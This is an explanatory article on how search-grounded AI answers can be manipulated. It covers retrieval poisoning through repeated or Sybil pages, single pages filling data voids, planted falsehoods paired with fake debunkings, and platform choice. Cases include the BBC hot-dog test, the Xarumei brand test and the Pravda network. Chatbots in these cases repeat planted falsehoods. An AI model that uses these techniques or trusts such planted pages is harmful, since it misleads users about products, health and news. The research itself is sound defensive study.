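# How AI answers drawn from web search can be manipulated, and whether weighing and tracing sources prevents it

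## How a search-based answer is made, and why counting sources can fail

Many AI systems answer questions by searching the web and summarising what they find. Google shows such a summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can search before they reply. A *search-grounded answer* is one that a large language model, the kind of program behind these products, writes from web pages retrieved for the question. It can include information newer than the model's training data, and it comes with links that the reader can open. But its quality depends on the pages retrieved, and anyone can publish a page, so someone who wants a particular answer can try to get it by publishing pages rather than tampering with the model. If a system gives more weight to claims that appear on many pages, one person can make a claim look well supported by publishing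 many pages that repeat it.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and got an AI Overview for 51.5% of the 5,000 that best represent what real users type. For political queries, which they tested separately, the figure was 93.8%. Marketers try to influence these answers through *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. GEO grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice of getting pages to rank high in search results. Plenty of GEO is honest, as when a hotel puts its opening dates in plain text.

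### From question to answer

The general method, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), is to fetch documents and give them to a language model as context for its answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six stages: the sources, the index, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the context, generation, and delivery of the response. On the open web, the sources are anything a search engine's crawler can read, including ministry websites, newspapers, company blogs and *user-generated content*, which is text that any visitor can post, such as Reddit comments or Wikipedia edits. The index stores these pages in pieces, usually with an embedding for each piece. An embedding is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so the system can find a passage that shares no keyword with the question.

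When a question comes in, the system first writes search queries, which may differ from the user's wording. In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model turns one question into several related searches that run at once. Google gives website owners the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, where the system also looks up herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Microsoft's systems may search in more than one round, basing follow-up queries on earlier results, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. More searches give manipulators more to target, because a page can reach an answer through any of them, including narrow ones on which hardly anybody has written. A question on which the web has little or no trustworthy material is called a *data void*, and a search on it retrieves whatever exists.

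Ranking then decides which pages are used. Google's AI features rely on its ordinary ranking systems, and a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in search with a snippet. Grossman and colleagues counted an average of 9.24 sources per AI Overview and 9.68 per answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 8.75 results on the first page of ordinary Google search. On average, an AI Overview and the ordinary results for the same query shared only 18% of their combined sources, and an AI Overview and Gemini shared only 11%, although all three come from Google. The two AI systems also drew less on popular, government and educational sites than ordinary search did. A first page of search results free of manipulated pages is therefore weak evidence that the AI answer above it is free of them too.

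The system picks passages from the pages that rank well and puts them into the model's prompt with the question. Apart from what it retains from training, the model has only these passages to write from, so a report that was not selected can't inform the answer. Finally, the system attaches links, but these are of limited help. Earlier work cited by Grossman and colleagues found that a quarter of the citations in such engines did not support the sentence beside them, and even a correct citation shows only that some page makes the claim.

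In ordinary search, according to Microsoft's *Evolving role of the index*, people evaluate the list of results themselves and recover easily from a bad one. Readers of a synthesised answer have to open the cited sources to check anything, and an early error can compound through later steps. Microsoft therefore wants facts with clear *provenance*, the record of where a claim first came from and which pages it passed through, but an ordinary link gives only the last of those pages.

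An outsider can interfere at several of these stages without touching the model or the user's prompt. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attack works by planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the defence papers deal mainly with that point. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to write about, which may not match what happens in practice.

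### Where repetition gets in

Repeating a claim across many pages can affect an answer before the model reads any of them. A retriever typically scores each document on its own, as Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman point out in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), so ten pages that make the same claim can all score well and take ten places in the results. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how often copies appear together, though in long documents rather than on the web. For about half of the 48 questions whose key fact was on more than one page, the top five results included both the expected page and a copy. An answer has about nine places for results, so each copy displaces something else. If copies of a false claim take all nine, the true reports never reach the prompt, and no later rule for weighing sources can recover them.

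Search companies have long limited repetition in their results. According to Microsoft's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?*, near-duplicate pages are often grouped into one cluster and represented by a single page. Google's guide to its ranking systems describes a similar filter and a rule that generally limits each site to two listings among the top results. These limits apply to pages that resemble each other or share a site, so they don't cover ten articles that put the same falsehood in different words on ten domains.

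Once the passages are in the prompt, the model's biases can affect its answer. *Repetition bias* is a tendency to favour a claim because its text appears more often in the context, even if it all comes from one source. *Majority bias* is a tendency to favour the claim that more of the listed sources make. Experiments have found both, though their strength varies with the model and the setting.

Extra copies of a document do not always affect an AI's answer. Ross and colleagues asked four fairly small models 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the answers could come only from the documents supplied. Adding copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly raise the share of right answers. Adding documents of different genres, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, raised it by 17% to 47%. All the documents supported the same answer, so the test did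 not show what happens when sources disagree. If the effect carries over to contested claims, a manipulator would gain more by varying the format than by repeating one text. A language model can write a fake news item, blog post and forum thread about as easily as three copies of one text.

Some systems are also designed so that the number of passages supporting a claim affects the answer. The research system RobustRAG, for example, generates a response from each retrieved passage separately and then aggregates the responses.

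How the big commercial products combine sources is mostly unknown, because most companies do not publish their methods. Google's guide for website owners describes how its systems retrieve pages and says they then review the information on them, but it gives no rule for pages that disagree. *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web*, in which Microsoft claims to supply search results to nearly every major AI assistant, is no more specific. Google does tell website owners that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking favours quality and other systems block spam. But Google has an interest in saying so, gives no figures, and leaves open the possibility that such mentions help somewhat.

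To find out whether a given product weighs claims by their frequency, outsiders have to plant repeated claims, or find existing ones, and watch how the answers change. People have long learned about search engines this way. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes note in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) that search algorithms tend to be proprietary, and that people infer how they work from the tricks website owners use on them.

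### What agreement is worth

Counting sources makes sense when they are *independent*, meaning that they gathered their information separately, so their agreement adds evidence. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts at even odds and each report is right 65% of the time. One report in favour multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which raises the probability of the claim to 0.65. Three independent reports in favour raise the odds to about 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.865, and ten raise the probability to about 0.998. Three independent reports will all be wrong only about 4% of the time, even though each is wrong 35% of the time.

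Here, the 0.65 determines each report's *reliability weight*, which is how much its statement counts when combined with others. The weights add on a logarithmic scale, so it makes sense to describe a group of reports as equivalent to some number of independent ones.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exactly how much the three reports are worth as evidence when they share a source, as a benchmark for an experiment on language models. In this set-up, the source is right with some probability, and each report repeats what the source holds but occasionally reverses it. Dependence is the correlation between one report being right and another being right. At 0 the reports' errors are unrelated, and at 1 the reports are copies of each other. Each report is right 65% of the time at every level of dependence, so only the amount of sharing changes.

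| Dependence | How often the source is right | How often a report flips it | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.00 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The row for 0.3 is easy to check by hand. If the claim is true, all three reports affirm it with probability 0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³, which is 0.386. If it is false, they all affirm it with probability 0.25 × 0.8³ + 0.75 × 0.2³, which is 0.134. The ratio is about 2.9 to 1, which gives a belief of 0.74. Even a thousand reports from this source could at most establish what the source holds. Because the source is right only 75% of the time, belief cannot exceed 0.75, and three reports already bring it close to that limit.

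Shao and colleagues cite an older formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, in which *k* reports with correlation ρ carry as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *k* gets.

Suppose next that two honest, independent reports support the truth and ten pages copy one false report. Counting every page gives the falsehood a surplus of eight, which makes its odds about 140 to 1, a probability of 0.99. Counting the copies as one source leaves two against one, and the truth has a probability of 0.65. Even that gives the copies too much weight, because it assumes their author is right 65% of the time. A page is not evidence for a claim if its author would have published it whether or not the claim was true. Giving the copies zero weight raises the probability of the truth to 0.78.

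Counting copied reports only once can also cause errors, because a system that mistakes independent reports for copies discards evidence. For two sources with three reports each, Shao and colleagues computed how far different rules stray on average from the correct probability. Counting every report is more accurate at dependence 0 and 0.3, while counting only the earliest report from each source is more accurate at 0.6 and 1. A system therefore has to find out which reports depend on each other, for instance with a detector that looks for signs of copying and links matching reports into a *copy chain*. A manipulator can respond by hiding the connection with *Sybil sources*, which appear separate but are controlled by one party. If ten of them pass as independent, the system again gives the falsehood a probability of 0.99.

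### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail to track the goal it stands for. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with a basketball example. In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise. Height is correlated with basketball skill, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is shorter. In the extremal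 variant, the measure takes values far outside the range where the correlation was observed. The tallest person on record, for example, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, the user changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like someone who takes up basketball in order to grow. In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals manipulates the measure because the user relies on it, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

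A count of web pages can fail in all four ways. People repeat catchy claims more than dull ones, which adds noise to the count. A claim that appears on fifty thousand pages within a week probably spread by a different process from one that appears on five. If people republish AI answers as web pages, the systems' own output raises the count. The manipulator's ten copies are an example of *adversarial Goodhart*, in which someone who knows a measure is being used acts to raise it without raising what it stands for. In Manheim and Garrabrant's sketch of the mechanism, the user selects for a measure that equals the goal plus some other quantity X. An agent who has seen the measure works to make X large in exactly the cases that serve the agent. X may be unrelated to the agent's wishes across all cases, but the two are correlated among the high-scoring cases that the user selects.

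Unlike noise, an adversary adapts when the user improves the measure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also notes that an adversary can control a few extreme cases more easily than all of them. On the web, a data void is such a case, because a handful of pages can be all the evidence there. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret, but doubts this would work against a much cleverer opponent. Deepak P and colleagues doubt that secrecy works even now for search engines, given how many clever people work on them. The companies don't disclose how they combine sources, which may give them some protection of this kind but also prevents outsiders from checking the method.

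In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and ask what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M. The answer depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the link between measure and goal weakens extremely slowly among the top scorers, so the measure remains usable for selection. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which huge values are rare but not negligible, stricter selection improves the goal at first but eventually makes it worse. In the limit, the top scorers are on average no better than candidates picked at random.

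A candidate with a low G needs a larger discrepancy to reach the threshold, and under a power law a larger discrepancy also tends to exceed the threshold by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately to candidates with a low G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the weak form, further selection is merely useless. Their rule of thumb for heavy tails is that when measure and goal correlate at 0.99, one should not select more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

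For a claim on the web, G is how well the evidence supports it, M is the number of pages that make it, and ξ is the number of those pages that exist for reasons other than the evidence. The theorems above assume that ξ is independent of G, and a manipulator breaks that assumption. People whose claim has good support have little need to manufacture pages, so ξ should be largest where support is worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have a theorem for this kind of case too. If the tail of ξ is thickest where G is lowest, selecting for M can lower the expected value of G without limit. This is a constructed worst case, and no one has measured these tails for claims on the web. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether an attacker could thicken them on purpose. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), restates the law without the assumption of independence.

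### Links, and the spam that followed

Early search engines such as AltaVista, launched in 1995, were manipulated too. They ranked pages largely by how well the words on them matched the query, so website owners stuffed pages with keywords, sometimes in hidden text. Deepak P and colleagues class this as adversarial Goodhart. In the late 1990s, Google began using links as evidence of what other people thought of a page. Its PageRank algorithm gives each page an importance score that depends on how many pages link to it and how important those pages are. Links were fairly reliable evidence at the time because people made them for their readers, and no search engine had yet given them a reason to do otherwise.

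The formula that Google's founders published in 1998 shows the weakness. A page's score is 0.15 plus 0.85 times the sum of the shares it receives from the pages that link to it, where each linking page divides its own score evenly among its outgoing links. The average page scores about 1. A new page that nobody links to still scores 0.15, and if it has only one outgoing link, it adds about 0.13 to the score of the page it links to. A thousand such pages add about 128, and one person can set up a thousand pages. This led to link farms, which are networks of sites that exist only to link, and to a trade in paid links. Link farms are Sybil sources in the sense above, because one person's opinion is counted as a thousand.

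Google still uses links to rank pages. Its guide to ranking systems lists PageRank as a core part, though much changed since the beginning. Google was still adding defenses against link spam in 2012, when it announced a new system called Penguin, which it made part of its core ranking in 2016. This history can be read as encouraging, because a measure under constant attack has stayed useful for more than 25 years, although it has needed continual repair and several other systems around it.

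Counting claims is cruder than PageRank, however, because PageRank weighs each link by the standing of the page it comes from, and a bare count of passages in a prompt does not. Google's defences against link spam also apply to the ranking of pages, which happens before a model compares passages. Spammers got around even PageRank's weighting by leaving links in the comment sections of respectable sites, which passed on some of the sites' importance. Someone who wants to plant a claim in an AI answer doesn't need the link, because the text of the comment may itself be among the nine or so sources that the model reads.

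## An invented hot-dog champion and an invented brand

A manipulator needs many pages to outnumber honest reports, but a single page may be enough on a subject that nobody else has written about. A BBC reporter tried this on live AI products with one false article about himself, and a search-marketing company tried it with a made-up business.

### The hot-dog test

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain followed up a tip from search optimization consultant Lily Ray that a blog post on one's own website could change the answers AI tools give other people. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal site titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". In it, he claimed that competitive hot-dog eating is a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a 2026 championship in South Dakota that never took place. He put himself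 first, with 7.5 hot dogs, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) reprinted the main passage of Germain's report. Less than 24 hours after the article went up, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT repeated its ranking when Germain asked about it. Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers added that the claim might be a joke. Germain then wrote "this is not satire" on the page, and for a while the systems seemed to treat it more seriously. This is an impression, not a count, but it suggests that whether the systems treated the page as a joke depended partly on its wording, which Germain controlled.

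Schneier's title refers to training data, but the claim almost certainly came in through retrieval, because a day is far too short for a company to retrain a model on a new page. That also makes Claude's result hard to interpret. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Claude may have been better at screening sources, or it may just have been slower to pick up the page.

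The trick worked on other subjects too. Ray published a blog post about an imaginary update to Google's search algorithm, finalised "between slices of leftover pizza". CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI — In Simple Ways — To Spread Misinformation* quotes the BBC's account of how ChatGPT and Google repeated the story, including the detail about pizza. Germain wrote a second article, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host typed in the question during the recording. The AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, whom Germain had made up, directing traffic with hoops.

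One imitator, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published a rival article that named her the champion, but the AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain. He guessed that his page had gained standing in search from his BBC article and several blog posts, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. If he is right, the first page on a subject nobody else has covered has an advantage over later ones, and articles debunking it can add to that advantage.

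The answers changed within days. Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview no longer named Germain and now said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT at first made up a list of hypothetical champions, then, when pressed, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. Gizmodo inferred that the companies had stepped in. Press coverage could explain the change equally well, because a search on the subject now returned articles about the hoax. A false claim that no reporters covered would not be corrected this way.

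### The Ahrefs test

Ahrefs sells tools for search marketing, including one that tracks how AI answers describe a brand, so it benefits when companies worry about this problem. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes its test. Makosiewicz, who works for Ahrefs, used an AI website builder to set up a site for Xarumei, a made-up maker of luxury paperweights, some priced in the thousands of dollars. A Google search for the name had returned nothing. The chatbot Grok then wrote 56 questions, most of which assumed something false, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights or that one batch had been defective.

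Makosiewicz put the questions to eight AI products, then added material to the web and asked them again. The new material included an FAQ on the company's site with denials such as "We have never been acquired". It also included three false accounts that contradicted the FAQ and one another:

- A glossy blog gave Xarumei 23 master artisans in "Nova City, California", along with celebrity endorsements.
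- A Reddit thread by a supposed insider named a founder, Robert Martinez, and a workshop in Seattle. It also told of a pricing glitch that had cut a $36,000 paperweight to $199.
- An "investigation" on Medium, a site where anyone can publish articles, debunked the obvious lies in the other accounts. It then supplied its own: a founder called Jennifer Lawson, a warehouse in Portland and about 600 paperweights a year.

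| Product | Before the new material | After it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | Right on 53–54 of 56 questions | Planted falsehoods in under 7% of answers; FAQ cited in 84% |
| Gemini and Google's AI Mode | Often declined to treat the company as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories; Gemini repeated falsehoods in roughly 37–39% of answers |
| Perplexity | Failed about 40%, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated false founders, cities and figures, at about the same rate as Gemini |
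| Grok | Mixed correct answers with invented artisans and stones | Combined several false accounts into confident answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Coped with neutral questions but not leading ones | Blended all three false accounts |
| Claude | Answered that the brand did not exist, without using its site | No change |

The Medium article was the most effective. When asked about the workshop in Nova City, Gemini replied that this location was fictional and that the company was based in an industrial district of Portland. It had rejected one false claim but accepted another from the article that debunked the first. This technique is easy for a manipulator, who can plant the false claims and then debunk them.

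Roger Montti criticised the study in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He argues that Xarumei cannot stand in for a real brand because it had no history, links or reviews that a system could use to recognise its website as official. He counts 49 of the 56 questions as leading. The false accounts answered those questions with names and numbers, while the FAQ mostly denied things or declined to disclose them. In his view, the test measured how well content fit the question, not whether it was true. He also notes that Claude earned its perfect score for scepticism without reading the site, and that it was reasonable for Perplexity to guess that "Xarumei" was a misspelling of "Xiaomi".

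Much of this criticism is fair. The leading questions make the 37–39% a poor estimate of what ordinary users would see, and Makosiewicz scored the answers alone. The FAQ and the false accounts also went up together, so the test can't separate their effects. But Montti goes too far when he writes that the test contained no lies, since there was no warehouse in Portland whichever site counts as official. The leading questions also don't explain the gap between products, because all eight received the same ones. ChatGPT had the same web to search as Perplexity and mostly kept to the FAQ. The models are a year old and their makers have since replaced them, so the ranking of products is of little use now, but the test still shows that systems with access to the same pages can handle them very differently.

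### Why one page is enough

Methods that compare sources need at least two, so they don't help when a single page fills a data void. Majority voting returns that page's claim because no other source offers a different one. A detector that merges copied reports also returns it, because there are no copies to merge.

A careful reader could still consider that no other source mentions the championship. A report that is right 65% of the time multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.86. If a real hot-dog championship among well-known journalists would go unmentioned elsewhere only one time in twenty, while an invented one always would, the lack of other mentions multiplies the odds by 0.05. Together, these factors reduce a claim that started at even odds to a probability of about 8.5%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a single uncorroborated page can leave a claim less likely than before.

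True claims often have only one source. Nobody else writes about a small shop's opening hours, whether or not the shop's own page has them right. A system that rejects every single-source claim would protect its users from Xarumei, but it would also fail every honest new business, which is Makosiewicz's complaint about Claude. To do better, the system has to estimate how much coverage a claim would have attracted if it were true.

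A detailed story probably beats a bare denial because it matches the question more closely and gives the model an answer. For example, "471 units through August 2024" answers a question about how many paperweights the company makes, while "we don't publish unit counts" does not. A denial also covers only the lies its author foresaw. Makosiewicz advises companies to publish their own specific facts and figures, but the test did not include such a page, so it doesn't show how well that works.

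In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often one page succeeds, which the two anecdotes and the marketing study could not show. They constructed 56 data voids in five topic areas, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. The figure was 42.3% for pages on established domains or on new domains that the researchers had submitted to search engines by hand. New domains left for search engines to discover lowered the average. An answer can cite a page and warn against it, but only 26.8% of the cited or used content came with a warning. About 22% of all answers passed the content on without one.

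Guerra and colleagues phrased the questions in neutral, excited and doubtful tones, and doubt lowered the success rate only slightly. Their data rule out an effect large enough to halve the odds. They also tested page features that earlier work had linked to citation by AI systems, and found five that helped: correct technical terms, a summary near the top, inline citations, statistics and safety guidance. These are reasonable signs of quality because careful writers tend to provide them, but someone can add them to a false page, which is another case of adversarial Goodhart, at the level of a single page.

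The main limit on the method is that someone has to ask about the product by name. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a made-up children's supplement, "Ulvexa". A planted page can shape the answer to "Is Ulvexa safe for my child?", but the researchers did not test broad questions such as which supplements are safe for children. The manipulator therefore has to spread the name first, for instance by praising the product in a forum for parents and urging them to look it up. Parents who look it up believe they are checking the claim for themselves.

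### Subjects that already have sources

Tests involving hot-dog champions and imaginary paperweights may reveal little about how AI answers questions on which good sources exist. Germain told Scientific American that AI is very good at a question like "What were Plato's big ideas?", because a million sources agree. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives spread by foreign states, although some researchers attribute the Russian propaganda that does get through to data voids. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that when researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI tools often cite, the tools picked up an invented concept but mostly did not pick up the other topics.

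So existing sources help, but a subject can be well covered while a particular claim or question about it is not. The researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described five ways to exploit this in ordinary search engines, and Guerra and colleagues adapted them for AI. One is to be early with breaking news. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs in Texas in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official information did. Another is to coin a term, such as "crisis actors", and encourage people to search for it. Manipulators can also take over a term that reliable writers have stopped using, or a loaded question that those writers never thought to answer.

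The remaining method relies on differences in how people word their searches. During a Vatican scandal in 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially led to separate groups of pages with different politics. Query fan-out may narrow that gap because an AI system can also search in words the user did not choose, but each extra search is another target for manipulation.

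In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI repeated a hoax about one of the most heavily covered people in the world, as Tom's Guide reported in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language report *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, traced the story to Reddit users running an experiment. They had spread fake posts, screenshots and a sham website claiming that Vice President Vance had bitten Trump and infected him. Nobody has a reason to deny such a story before it exists. The day's ordinary news showed that Trump was alive, but it didn't use words that match a search for Trump and rabies.

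Someone without an audience can also fill a void. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a real company with a fictional website misled Google's AI. The site presented the company as a multinational oil-storage business, but its listed phone numbers matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston and an OB-GYN office, among others. Elliott, an investigative reporter at ProPublica, thought for a time that the story he was finishing had missed something major.

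A milder case comes from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency with plenty of real reviews, dozens of them positive. In *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, the agency describes asking AI models what people say about working with it. Most mentioned high turnover among account managers, a complaint the agency traced to one client's review from 2018. The review may have been fair when the client wrote it. General praise doesn't address staff turnover, so a single page that does can supply the answer. The agency also found AI mostly right about its basic facts.

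The objection therefore holds against the idea that one page can overturn any answer. It is less reassuring for questions about a new product, a small company or this morning's news, where voids are common and a wrong answer can lose people money or harm their health. No one has measured what share of real questions are of this kind.

### Google's spam policy and later tests

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its rules for websites. The definition already covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or vanish from the results, either automatically or after a human review. In its *Latest documentation updates*, Google calls the change a clarification, made so that website owners would know that the spam policies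 apply to all of Google Search. By Google's account, such manipulation was therefore already against the rules when Germain's article got through in February.

The specific practices on the policy page mostly involve volume and disguise. They include generating many pages mainly to influence rankings, setting up multiple sites to hide this, reposting other sites' content with synonyms, and buying expired domains for their reputation. Those rules could catch the ten copied pages of a crude manipulator. A single original article on its author's own site fits none of them. It still falls under the general definition of spam if its purpose is to deceive, and Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam. But to apply that definition, Google has to work out that the article is false, or why someone wrote it, and the text alone may not show either.

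The BBC returned to the subject that month. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) summarises the BBC's findings that misleading pages could influence AI Overviews and other major chatbots, and that similar tactics had appeared around medical supplements and retirement finances. Until safeguards improve, Ray said to the BBC, people should take it for granted that someone is manipulating them.

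Liu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) report a similar result in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They published posts on public platforms about a fabricated concept with no earlier presence on the web. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI search products cited the posts, including all four in the study that mainly serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and Google's AI search. Some of the work may predate the new policy, so the study is not a clean test of it. It does show that Germain's result was not limited to one website or one week.

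Liu and colleagues also compared places to publish, using pairs of matched topics with little competing material. One article on a platform that an AI product already cited often had more effect than over 20 posts on platforms it seldom cited. A self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. Germain's personal site did far better, perhaps because it was well established and belonged to a known journalist. That would fit Guerra and colleagues' study, in which established domains had a higher success rate.

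That makes enforcement harder. Google can demote a spammer's own website without harming many others, but it can hardly remove Reddit or Medium from its results over one false post. Google or the platform has to find the individual post instead. Liu and colleagues chose 22 publishing platforms that AI products cite often or widely, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

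## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The hot-dog article worked because nobody else had written on its subject. The Pravda network relies on volume instead. Its websites automatically republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, and much of it concerns the war in Ukraine, which the world's press covers every day. The websites have no connection with the Russian news outlets called Pravda. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 as part of a larger operation it called Portal Kombat. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* links the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

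If any manipulator could make claims credible to AI systems by publishing a large number of pages, the Pravda network should be able to. Two audits in the spring of 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether it had.

### Output and readership

NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, counted about 150 sites in the Pravda network, covering 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. About 40 are Russian-language sites named after regions of Ukraine, and a few cover themes such as NATO instead of regions. The sites only repost material from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, often in clumsy machine translation.

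The usual figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024. It goes back to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), where it is an estimate from early 2025 and not a count for 2024. The researchers took ten of the network's 97 distinct sites, found 2,134 articles published over 48 hours, and scaled this up to all the sites and a full year. More than half of those articles came from one Serbian-language site, without which the same calculation gives about two million. But the sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours by itself, so the American Sunlight Project thinks its estimate is too low. A dashboard described in DFRLab's *The Pravda network* counted more than 3.7 million articles, so the order of magnitude seems right. (DFRLab is the Digital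 Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.)

Many of these articles are ordinary news. Of 100 articles that the American site published on 30 January 2025, 20 were about the previous day's plane crash in Washington. NewsGuard identified 207 false claims across the whole network.

Hardly anyone reads the Pravda sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer. The 12 X accounts that still worked had about 24 followers each and all followed one another.

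### Are language models the intended audience?

The Pravda network's sites have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded from this that the sites are probably meant for machines rather than people. It coined the term *LLM grooming* for publishing large amounts of material so that large language models (LLMs) take it in and repeat it. The group was mainly concerned with training data. Crawlers collect the pages, developers train a model on them, and the model picks up the narrative.

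The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The same report offers two other motives, which could operate alongside it. One is to saturate the web so that people, or secondary sources such as Wikipedia, are more likely to come across the material. The other is to place a claim where people will see it in several places, since people tend to believe what they have encountered several times (the illusory truth effect). Search engine optimization, which Viginum had noticed on the sites, would serve all three motives.

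The American Sunlight Project also argues from timing, dating the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, and a footnote in the project's own report says early 2022, both of which are before ChatGPT's release.

Another possible explanation for the tiny readership is that automatic copying costs very little and impresses whoever pays for it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. That is also a reason to be cautious about the best-known quotation on the subject. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Russian officials had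 clearly heard the idea by then, but the quotation doesn't show why the operators built the network.

The funding is clearer in a more recent case unrelated to Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank, which published about a hundred unsigned reports and more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid that firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. *The Guardian* described the project as an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

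### The NewsGuard audit

NewsGuard published its audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), on 6 March 2025. It tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity, on 15 false narratives that the network had spread. One was that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, in Ukraine. NewsGuard used three prompts for each narrative: an "innocent" one that asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one that assumes it is true, and a "malign actor" one written as if by someone who wants help spreading it. This gave 45 answers per chatbot and 450 in all, according to Daly's summary for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media.

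*Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 151 answers (33.55%), gave no response in 82 (18.22%) and debunked the claim in 217 (48.22%). Seven of the ten chatbots linked to articles from the Pravda network.

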